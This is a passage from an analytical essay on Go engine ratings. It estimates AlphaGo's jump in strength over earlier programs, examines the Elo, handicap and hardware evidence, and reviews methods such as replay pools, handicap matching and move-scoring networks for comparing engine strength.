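| One machine, 2 graphics processors | 2738 | 809 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 12–19 |
| One machine, 1 graphics processor | 2181 | 252 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4–6 |

The last two ratings come from DeepMind's hardware tests at 2 seconds a move. The eight-processor version has the same rating, 2890, in those tests and in the 5-second tournament, so DeepMind presumably used it to align the two sets of ratings. A program with more time per move might lose less strength from a missing processor.

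Handicap games measure the single-machine version's lead more directly. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving four stones with komi, which amounts to three free moves. A 77% score corresponds to a lead of 210 points beyond the handicap. A free move was worth 199 points to Crazy Stone, so the total gap was about four free moves. The same calculation for Zen gives nearly five. Both figures are closer to the 4.2 ranks implied by 230 points per rank than to the 6.4 implied by 150.

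Human ranks give a smaller jump. Fan Hui was a 2p, which the European system places at about 7.3 dan. Crazy Stone's 6 dan on KGS corresponds to roughly 5 dan in Europe, 2.3 ranks below Fan Hui. Distributed AlphaGo's lead over Fan Hui was 232 points, a little under one rank using the EGF's figure of 248 points per rank at 7 dan. The whole jump from Crazy Stone to distributed AlphaGo is then about 3.2 ranks. This estimate could be wrong by a rank or more, because a professional title is a poor guide to one person's strength and Crazy Stone never played Fan Hui in the tournament. Even so, a jump of eight ranks seems unlikely.

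All these figures compare AlphaGo with the best program of 2015, which was itself behind the older trend. Improving one rank a year from Zen's 6 dan in 2012 would have led to about 9 dan in late 2015, three ranks above the actual level of the MCTS programs. AlphaGo's 5.3-rank jump therefore put it 2.3 ranks above the older trend. At 150 points a rank, it was 5.1 ranks above the trend, and on the human-rank estimate it was barely above it. AlphaGo arrived between zero and five years earlier than the trend as of 2011 predicted, and decades earlier than the trend from 2012 to 2015 predicted.

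### How much was hardware?

Brundage's main objection to the size of the jump is that AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals. He noted that the version with one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X. In his view, comparing distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes two records, one for small teams with small machines and one for a large team with a very large machine.

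But the version with one graphics processor understates AlphaGo's strength on a single machine. A second graphics processor added 557 points, and the next six added 152 in total. The full single-machine version gave two processors to the policy network and six to the value network, so with only one, the two networks presumably had to share it. With two, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 809 points, two thirds of the published jump. Both programs ran on single machines of the same specification, though Crazy Stone couldn't use the graphics processors.

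More hardware alone would not have made the older programs that strong. Distributed AlphaGo had 1,202 ordinary processors to Crazy Stone's 32, which is 5.2 doublings. At Grace's rate of 100 points per doubling, the same number of processors would have given Crazy Stone about 520 more points, less than half the 1,211-point gap. Even that assumes that the gain per doubling didn't shrink and that Crazy Stone ran as well on a cluster as on one machine. Closing the whole gap at that rate would have taken about 4,400 times as much computing power.

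If computing power doubles every two years, however, 5.2 doublings are also about ten years of hardware progress, which DeepMind bought all at once. As *performance trends in ai* (2017) observes about AlphaGo's own tests, exponential growth in hardware produces only roughly linear growth in Elo. An Elo trend line therefore already accounts for gradually improving hardware, but not for a team that suddenly spends much more.

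Playing hardware was also only part of what went into AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues used 50 graphics processors to train the policy network for about three weeks, refine it by self-play for a day, and train the value network for another week. The single-machine version used the same trained networks. Brundage also counts a team of 15 to 20 people, one or two of whom had worked on Facebook's program, and a large collection of human games from KGS. He had not checked what data other programs used, but Silver and colleagues report that the strongest earlier ones already used policies trained to predict expert moves. His point about teams fits Grace's list of the main programs of 2013, all of which were written by individuals, pairs or university groups.

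In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo's policy network alone ranked above Pachi but below Zen and Crazy Stone. This result doesn't support Brundage's claim that AlphaGo's networks outperformed every existing search program without any search. Most of AlphaGo's lead came from combining networks with search.

After 2015, each new version of AlphaGo had a higher rating than the one before it, even though the power consumption of the chips fell overall. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) compare the chips' rated power consumption. It was over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan, about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and a small fraction of that for Master and Zero, which each used four of Google's TPU chips. TPUs evaluate neural networks faster than graphics processors, so some of AlphaGo Lee's gain still came from hardware, but not from using more machines.

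Brundage tried to predict AlphaGo's rating in the Lee Sedol match from hardware alone. He extended the results of the hardware tests from 2 seconds a move to about 5 minutes, and reached about 3500. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 8 graphics processors to 280, or 5.1 doublings, added 278 points, which is 54 a doubling. Going from 2 seconds to 5 minutes is 7.2 doublings, which adds 390 points to 3140 and gives 3530. AlphaGo Lee was later rated 3739 at only 5 seconds a move, so DeepMind had improved the program itself by more than Brundage expected to gain from the extra time.

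In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues also isolated the part of the later improvement that came from network design. They trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Changing from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to a residual network, in which layers pass their input forward along with their output, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. These gains may be inflated because they were measured in games among closely related programs, but more powerful hardware can't explain them.

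### Gaps between versions of AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind described AlphaGo as "many dan ranks stronger than any previous Go program". After the Lee Sedol match, players discussed a report that a newer version was four stones stronger. In the forum thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, one contributor suggested that the new version might just exploit the weakness Lee had found in the fourth game. If so, the handicap would be a poor measure of its strength against people.

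At the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, DeepMind's David Silver compared several versions of AlphaGo in handicap stones. According to Okun, who covered the event for the *American Go E-Journal*, Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph* instead describes the last two figures as handicaps at which the newer version beat the older one. If so, the true gaps could be larger.

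| Gap | Elo points | Stones, May 2017 | Points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan over Crazy Stone | 1,211 | 4 | 303 |
| AlphaGo Lee over AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 3 | 198 |
| Master over AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 3 | 373 |
| Zero over Master | 327 | None given | |

Both of the later gaps are three stones, but one is nearly twice the other in Elo. A stone may be worth more between stronger players. The larger gap, 1,119 points, may also be too high, since it is based on few or no wins for AlphaGo Lee. If DeepMind kept the komi in these games, as it did in 2015, the handicaps amounted to three, two and two free moves, and the Elo points per move rise to 404, 298 and 560.

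The stone figures add up to a ten-stone gap between Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, and Master. That would make Master 16 dan, but Labelle and gennan put perfect play at about 13 or 14 dan. Counting free moves instead of stones gives a gap of seven and puts Master at 13 dan. That is still at or near perfect play, which would leave AlphaGo Zero hardly any room to beat it 89–11. The estimates of perfect play are rough guesses, but it seems more likely that some of the stone figures are too high.

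The accounts also differ on which version played the handicap games. The 2016 paper reports that the single-machine version played four-stone games and that the distributed version, AlphaGo Fan, played none. Silver may have had results from later games, or he may have used the single-machine results.

Silver warned his audience that these stones don't convert directly into handicaps against humans. Professionals at the summit suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays safely when it is ahead rather than widening its margin, as in the first game against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, which it won by half a point. A version that starts with three extra stones is ahead from the first move, so it may give away points until the other version catches up. The handicap at which the stronger version wins would then overstate how much stronger it is. When Power (2017) repeated the three-stone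 figure in the *E-Journal* the following month, the development team's claim was now qualified with "theoretically", and he advised readers not to dwell on it. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017), DeepMind's post after the match, mentions neither stones nor Elo gaps.

Handicap games between programs and people support the warning. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, Uberdude compared turning such Elo gaps into stones to "converting apples to volts". He cited a series between Leela Zero and Haylee, whom he thought a little weaker than Fan Hui. Leela Zero beat her so heavily in even games and at two stones that he would have expected her to lose at three stones too, but she won easily because the program began to play silly moves.

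*Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) reports a similar surprise at a higher level. Given one extra move at the start, Lee Sedol beat HanDol, a program that no human had beaten before. Some people rated HanDol level with Master or above it, and Master is about 1,350 points above Lee Sedol on AlphaGo's scale. If so, the extra move would have to be worth at least 1,350 points to make the game even, several times any estimate of a free move's value. But this was only one game, and HanDol may not have been trained to give handicaps. David Wu found that such training could shift a three-stone match by hundreds of points.

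### What 100–0 and 89–11 establish

Two different versions of AlphaGo Zero achieved the 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee and the rating of 5185, though readers often attribute both to the same program. The version that won 100–0, the result DeepMind led with in its announcement, had a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) and had trained for three days. The version rated 5185, which beat Master 89–11, had 40 blocks and had trained for 40 days.

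A score of 100–0 sets a floor under the gap and no ceiling. If the games are independent, it implies with 95% confidence that the winner's chance in each game is at least 97%, a lead of about 607 Elo points. The chance of such a score rises with the true lead like this:

| True lead | Chance of winning all 100 games |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 607 | 5% |
| 800 | 37% |
| 1,119 | 85% |
| 1,446 | 98% |

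The result therefore rules out a lead as small as 400 points, but it is consistent with leads of both 1,100 and 5,000. Even the lower bound of 607 assumes that the games were independent, and two programs that keep reaching the same openings may play closer to 20 different games than 100. But the match has strengths that the tournament lacks, because Zero played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits, and ran on 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48.

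An 89–11 score is more useful for measuring a gap because the loser won some games. It implies a gap of 363 Elo points, and DeepMind's method for confidence intervals gives a range of about 81% to 94% for Zero's chance of winning a game.

AI Impacts uses Master's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in May 2017 to date superhuman play. Grace reasons that three games don't prove Master was the better player, but that if it would have won more than 11% of games against him, then Zero, which beat Master 89% of the time, would beat him more than half the time. This is correct in Elo terms, because a player who wins 11% of games is 363 points behind, which is exactly Zero's lead over Master. Given the uncertainty in Zero's 89–11 score against Master, the threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

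Master is well above the threshold. A player with an 11% chance of winning each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts, and a player with a 19% chance about once in 146. Master's 60 online games, which were shorter than official ones, included three more wins against Ke Jie. Winning all six games against him implies, with 95% confidence, at least a 61% chance per game, and winning all 60 online games against top professionals implies at least 95%. These results support the conclusion for Master directly, without relying on Zero.

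The inference could fail at the step from Master to Zero, because it assumes that a program that beats another program will also beat people. The adversary that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs shows that this is not always true. However, its makers trained it only against KataGo, while Zero learned only from its own games and could not specialise in Master's mistakes. The 2017 paper reports no games between Zero and a human, so the assumption remains untested for Zero.

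The date is also somewhat uncertain. AI Impacts treats Zero as a version of October 2017, but *Nature* received the paper on 7 April, before the Ke Jie match, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's article. Some version of Zero therefore already existed when Master played him. AlphaGo Lee may even have been ahead of the best humans in March 2016. Its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol implies a lead of 241 points, and Ke Jie's Goratings figure in mid-2015 was only 75 points above Lee's. A five-game match is too short to settle this, since a player with a 34% chance of winning each game would score at least 4–1 about one time in twenty.

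### Was it a break in the trend?

DeepMind's own case for a break in the trend is in the abstract of the 2016 paper, where Silver and colleagues call a win over a human professional a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". The paper's main text cites three works for this, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two were already more than a decade old when AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so only the 2014 article, in the magazine *Wired*, could support the claim that the win came early. Brundage identifies Rémi Coulom as the source of the forecast in *Wired*.

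Coulom's forecast looks reasonable for its time, given the ratings. Fan Hui was 979 points above Crazy Stone, which is 4.3 ranks at 230 points per rank or 6.5 ranks at 150. At one rank a year, a program would have caught him in four to seven years. But in 2014 the best programs had been stuck at 6 dan for two years, and at the plateau's slower rate it would have taken 15 to 23 years. A forecaster who expected progress to stay that slow would have predicted more than a decade.

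Jon Diamond, then president of the British Go Association, who had written one of the earliest Go programs, also spoke of a "large, sudden jump in strength". The investment firm ARK Invest's *alphago beating lee sedol* describes a more than hundredfold improvement in one year, "the equivalent of ten years of progress using prior techniques". If that means a hundredfold change in the odds of winning, the jump is 800 Elo points, or 80 points a year over ten years. The older programs on AlphaGo's scale gained almost twice as much per year, and at that rate 800 points would take a little over five years.

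Brundage attributes the surprise more to the forecasts than to AlphaGo. Nobody had rigorously surveyed experts on Go, and some who gave opinions were less pessimistic than Coulom. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also thinks progress had begun to speed up before DeepMind published anything. Darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months, and Zen19X reached 7 dan in January 2016, the month AlphaGo's paper came out. He allowed that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend, but thought a forecaster who had adjusted for the size of the team, the data and the hardware would have expected a result above the trend line.

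The earlier record gives him some support that he didn't cite. The Ing handicap fell by four stones in one year in the 1990s, about as much as single-machine AlphaGo's measured lead over Crazy Stone. MCTS took programs from about 10 kyu to 2 or 3 dan within a few years, a gain of 11 or 12 ranks, which is larger than any estimate of AlphaGo's jump. The trend of one stone a year is an average over flat stretches and sudden gains. Measured in amateur ranks, AlphaGo was another sudden gain, unusually large for such a high level of play.

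His argument is weaker for the versions after AlphaGo Fan. Adjusting for hardware and staff could explain a few hundred points of AlphaGo Fan's lead, but it doesn't explain how the next two versions, on less hardware, gained another 1,714 points, or six stones, in 15 months by DeepMind's figures. Even if self-play had inflated that gain fivefold, as Uberdude estimated for Leela Zero, about 340 points would remain. That is some 270 a year, compared with roughly 150 a year for the programs before AlphaGo.

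That would make it a change of slope as well as a jump, but two versions are too few to establish a new slope.

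## How can strength be compared without converting between scales?

Estimates of AlphaGo's jump in strength ranged from about three to eight ranks, largely because each converted Elo points into ranks differently. Testers can avoid this conversion by having old and new programs play each other in one pool, or by judging the moves in recorded games against a fixed reference. Both methods still rely on assumptions and take more work than a conversion.

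### Replaying old and new programs on one machine

In September and October 2018 the forum user xela, an Australian 3 dan, played dozens of programs against each other on a home PC and posted the results in *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*. CGOS already had ratings for such programs, but xela found it very hard to learn which hardware and settings they were based on. An earlier thread, *Engine Tournament*, had sorted programs into leagues, which ranked them without measuring how far apart they were in strength. So xela fitted ratings with BayesElo and fixed GNU Go 3.8 at 1500.

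The PC had a six-core Ryzen 5 2600 processor and a GTX 1070 graphics card. By 3 October it had run 1,326 games among 61 entries with one minute per player for the whole game, and 1,396 games among 52 entries with five minutes. Many entries are the same program with different settings.

| Entry | Rating at one minute | Rating at five minutes | Games at five minutes | 95% range at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
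| Leela Zero with an ELF network | 3717 | 4544 | 46 | 4432 to at least 4555 |
| Leela 0.11, with graphics card | 2990 | 3414 | 88 | 3314–3512 |
| Leela 0.11, processor only | 2126 | 2759 | 72 | 2667–2850 |
| Pachi 12.10 with a network | 2028 | 2429 | 64 | 2316–2535 |
| Pachi 12.10 without a network | 1818 | 2137 | 80 | 2029–2249 |
| Fuego | 1338 | 1865 | 72 | 1760–1972 |
| GNU Go 3.8 | 1500 | 1500 | 106 | Anchor |

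A list like this separates effects that ratings from different servers mix together. At five minutes, the graphics card added 655 points to Leela's rating, but Leela running on the processor alone was still rated 894 points above Fuego.

Changing the time limit could even reverse the order of two programs. Fuego was 162 points below GNU Go at one minute and 365 above it at five, while the gap between GNU Go and the ELF network grew from 2,217 points to 3,044. In DeepMind's tournament, with 16 processors and five seconds a move, Fuego was 717 points above GNU Go. xela then tried to predict ratings for 20-minute games, assuming that strength grows with the logarithm of the time, and put the program DreamGo 172 points above a Leela Zero network running on a CPU. DreamGo lost their 20-minute match 6–2. Eight games are weak evidence, but a replay result is only safe to quote for the time limit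 at which it was measured.

Measuring a rating gap precisely takes many games. Under the Elo formula, *n* games between equal players measure the gap between them to within about 680/√*n* points, so 46 games give ±100 and about 740 games give ±25. xela estimated that good ratings for 50 programs would need around 1,000 games, which could take 83 days of continuous play at an hour per player per game. The 20-minute series therefore used matches of eight games, and its top entry was rated 3726, with a range from 3523 to 4038.

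The 95% ranges at the two ends of the five-minute list are unreliable. In the first version, the ELF network had a rating of 4561 but a range of 4377 to 4490, which doesn't contain the rating. xela blamed a skewed probability distribution, but it seems more likely that BayesElo ignored everything outside a 3,000-point window. On the October list, the six lowest entries have ratings from 975 to 1500, but their lower bounds all fall between 1556 and 1558. The highest upper bound is 4555, almost exactly 3,000 points higher.

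Replaying also doesn't solve the additivity problem. The ELF network's opponents had an average rating of 4415, so its lead over GNU Go is a sum of many smaller gaps, as on AlphaGo's scale. Another forum user, pnprog, soon converted the ratings to stones at 100 points each, which put Leela Zero 27 stones above GNU Go, "something like 21 dan". xela thought 27 was about right but that the gap could be anywhere from 20 to 35. All of these estimates exceed the guesses for perfect play.

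Much of xela's work was refereeing. DreamGo was thinking during its opponents' turns, which gained it about 100 rating points at five minutes, partly because it took computing power from the opponent on the same PC. Oakfoam used only six or seven of its 20 minutes. A program called AQ crashed in one of its two games, and xela dropped it. In two other games both programs passed early and disagreed about who was ahead, so xela looked at the boards and awarded one win to each. The PC itself kept crashing in slow games between strong programs. xela later added KataGo, but only in fast games, and by then some older networks had disappeared from their download folder. Coulom had the same difficulty with his own three-year-old version of Crazy Stone. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test it in new games.

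### Starting from sampled positions

Opening traps like those on CGOS can lower a program's rating by many points. Suppose two programs are equal except in the 30% of their games that reach a trap, where one of them has only a 10% chance of winning. That program will win 38% of all their games and appear 85 points weaker.

In Yamashita's thread, David Wu proposed starting games from a large sample of professional positions and playing each one once with each colour. The large sample would keep any single line from deciding many games, and swapping colours would cancel any advantage a position gives to one side. Modern openings would still appear, because professionals have adopted many of the programs' ideas since about 2017.

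Playing each position twice, with the programs swapping sides, doesn't make lopsided positions useful, though. If equal players would win 90% of games from the better side, each program will usually win once and lose once, whichever is stronger. By the Elo formula, such a game gives only about 36% as much information as a balanced one. A tester could discard lopsided positions, but would need a strong program to identify them.

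Wu had picked move 20 without much thought and expected that finding the right number would take some experimenting. A later start gives more variety but tests less of each program's own opening play. Wu also thought that if some programs read ladders well and others cannot, the gaps in strength between them will not add up, however varied the openings are.

### Finding the handicap that makes games even

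Another way to compare two programs is to adjust the handicap until each wins half the games, then report that handicap. Suppose the stronger program wins 70% of games when it gives three stones and 40% when it gives four. These scores correspond to a lead of 147 Elo points and a deficit of 70, so the even handicap is about 3.7 stones by interpolation. Testers can also try handicaps between whole stones by changing komi, since a stone is worth about 14 points on the board. This method doesn't require knowing how many Elo points a rank is worth.

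Handicap games can keep scores near 50%, where they are most informative. After 100 games, a 50–50 score fixes the Elo gap to within about 68 points either way, while a 98–2 score leaves it anywhere from about 450 to 900. DeepMind's four-stone entries gave part of this benefit. Vargo's 6–4 handicap match came closer to even, but with only ten games, the true win rate could be anything from 31% to 83%.

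However, many programs have never learned to play with a handicap. AlphaGo and its successors guide their search by the estimated chance of winning. KataGo estimates that a player who has given an equal opponent one free move has only a 6.2% chance. If each further free move reduced the odds by the same factor, a program giving three would see a chance below one in a thousand after every move it considered. It would then have almost no basis for telling a stubborn move from a silly one. The program receiving the stones has the opposite problem. Nearly every move looks like a win, so it can give away points with little effect on its estimated chance of winning. KataGo also predicts the score, which gives it another way to compare moves.

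An even-score handicap therefore measures handicap skill as well as strength. Wu's estimate of what handicap training is worth implies that two programs of equal strength in even games could have an even-score handicap of several stones. Unless both programs have had handicap training, the result applies only to that pair.

### Scoring moves against a reference

Strength can be compared by judging moves from existing games, so the comparison can include players and programs that can no longer take part in a tournament. The judge's assessment of the moves then serves as the scale.

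Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a neural network to estimate strength from game records. Their data came from Fox, the Chinese server, and comprised 45,000 games from each of 11 ranks, 495,000 in all. The top nine ranks were 9 dan down to 1 dan, followed by 1–2 kyu and 3–5 kyu. Given a position and the move someone played there, the network outputs a score β. In training, it averages the scores of seven random moves from each rank, and the training adjusts it to make this product as large as possible:

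$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_{i+1}}+\dots+e^{\beta_{11}}}$$

Here β₁ is the average for 9 dan and β₁₁ the average for 3–5 kyu. Each factor is the chance that a rank comes first among itself and all weaker ranks. With only two ranks, the formula would be the Elo curve, applied to moves instead of games.

To rank an unknown set of games, the network averages the scores of all the moves and picks the rank whose average is nearest. On 9,900 test games, it chose the right rank more than 80% of the time from 15 games and 97.5% of the time from 100. An older method, which trains a network to name the rank directly, reached 49% from 100 games. If a miss by one rank counts as correct, the new estimator was right nearly 80% of the time from a single game and more than 99% of the time from six. A version trained only on 9 dan and 3–5 kyu games, with none from the nine ranks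 in between, passed 80% with 38 games.

The 15 games in these tests were drawn at random from everyone at a rank, so they could come from 15 different people. Averaging over many players hides individual style, and one person with unusual habits may be harder to place. The accuracy is also measured against Fox's labels, which have faults. Chen and colleagues found 9 dan the easiest rank to recognise, because it is the top of the scale and includes professionals and programs as well as strong amateurs. The 3 dan games were harder than average to recognise, because new players can't register above that rank and many who hold it are stronger. An estimate of "5 dan" means 5 dan on Fox, which the 2020 survey puts two or more ranks below 5 dan on KGS.

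Programs are harder to rate this way, because the network learned from human moves. Chen and colleagues used the first version of their network to steer a program's search towards a chosen rank. Even when set to 9 dan, the program won at most 6% of games against the later version set to 5 dan. The search kept reaching moves that people rarely play, which the network scored wrongly. Adding random moves as a twelfth, weakest rank largely fixed this. The ranks were then in the right order, but the programs were much closer together in strength than people of those ranks would be. In a round robin with 250 games per pairing, the 8 dan setting was 423 Elo points above the 1–2 kyu setting, or 53 points a rank, about half of what European games give for players around 1 dan.

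Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, built KataGo-Bench-1K to test large language models on 1,000 positions from games at various levels. A move counts as correct if it is among the candidates of the Go program KataGo, of which the annotations list ten. For comparison, they also tested versions of KataGo that imitate people of a given rank.

| Player | Correct moves |
|---|---|
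| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model tested | 34.3% |
| KataGo imitating an 18 kyu | 67.4% |
| KataGo imitating a 1 dan | 79.7% |
| KataGo imitating a 5 dan | 85.5% |
| KataGo imitating a 9 dan | 87.8% |
| LoGos (32B), the language model they trained to play Go | 88.6% |

To check the benchmark, Ma and colleagues held a tournament among several of the models, computed Elo ratings with a K-factor of 32, and found a correlation of 0.92 between rating and score. A high correlation is easy to get when the players range from weak to strong, and it doesn't show that the test can separate players of similar strength. Scores for the 26 steps from 18 kyu to 9 dan span about 20 percentage points, and the last four steps, from 5 dan to 9 dan, span only 2.3. The paper gives no error bars, but with 1,000 positions, a score near 87% has a margin of error of about two points from sampling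 alone. The benchmark can therefore barely tell a 5 dan from a 9 dan, and LoGos's 0.8-point lead over the 9 dan imitation is well within that margin.

LoGos also had an advantage because its training rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly, whereas the imitations learned from human games. When KataGo misjudges a position, a player who gets it right is marked down, which matters for the ring-shaped groups that amateurs have used to beat KataGo. Amateurs accepted 96.5% of the 226 LoGos moves they judged, though those moves probably came from different positions.

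A count of good moves also gives every mistake the same weight. In one game that Ma and colleagues describe, LoGos was well ahead of a professional-level program for 160 moves, made several mistakes in the next 40, and lost. Those few mistakes decided the game but hardly change an average.

### What a rating claim should state

Publishing a few details with each rating could narrow most of the disagreements between scales. Here are those details for Pachi without a network, which is rated 2137 on xela's five-minute list.

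| Detail | Pachi's entry |
|---|---|
| Pool | 52 entries, all on one PC |
| Anchor | GNU Go 3.8 at 1500 |
| Version | Pachi 12.10, network switched off |
| Hardware | Ryzen 5 2600 processor, six cores |
| Time limit | Five minutes per player for the whole game |
| Number of games | 80 |
| Interval | 2029 to 2249, at 95% |
| Conversion | None, though xela expects the list to match European ratings to within a couple of hundred points |
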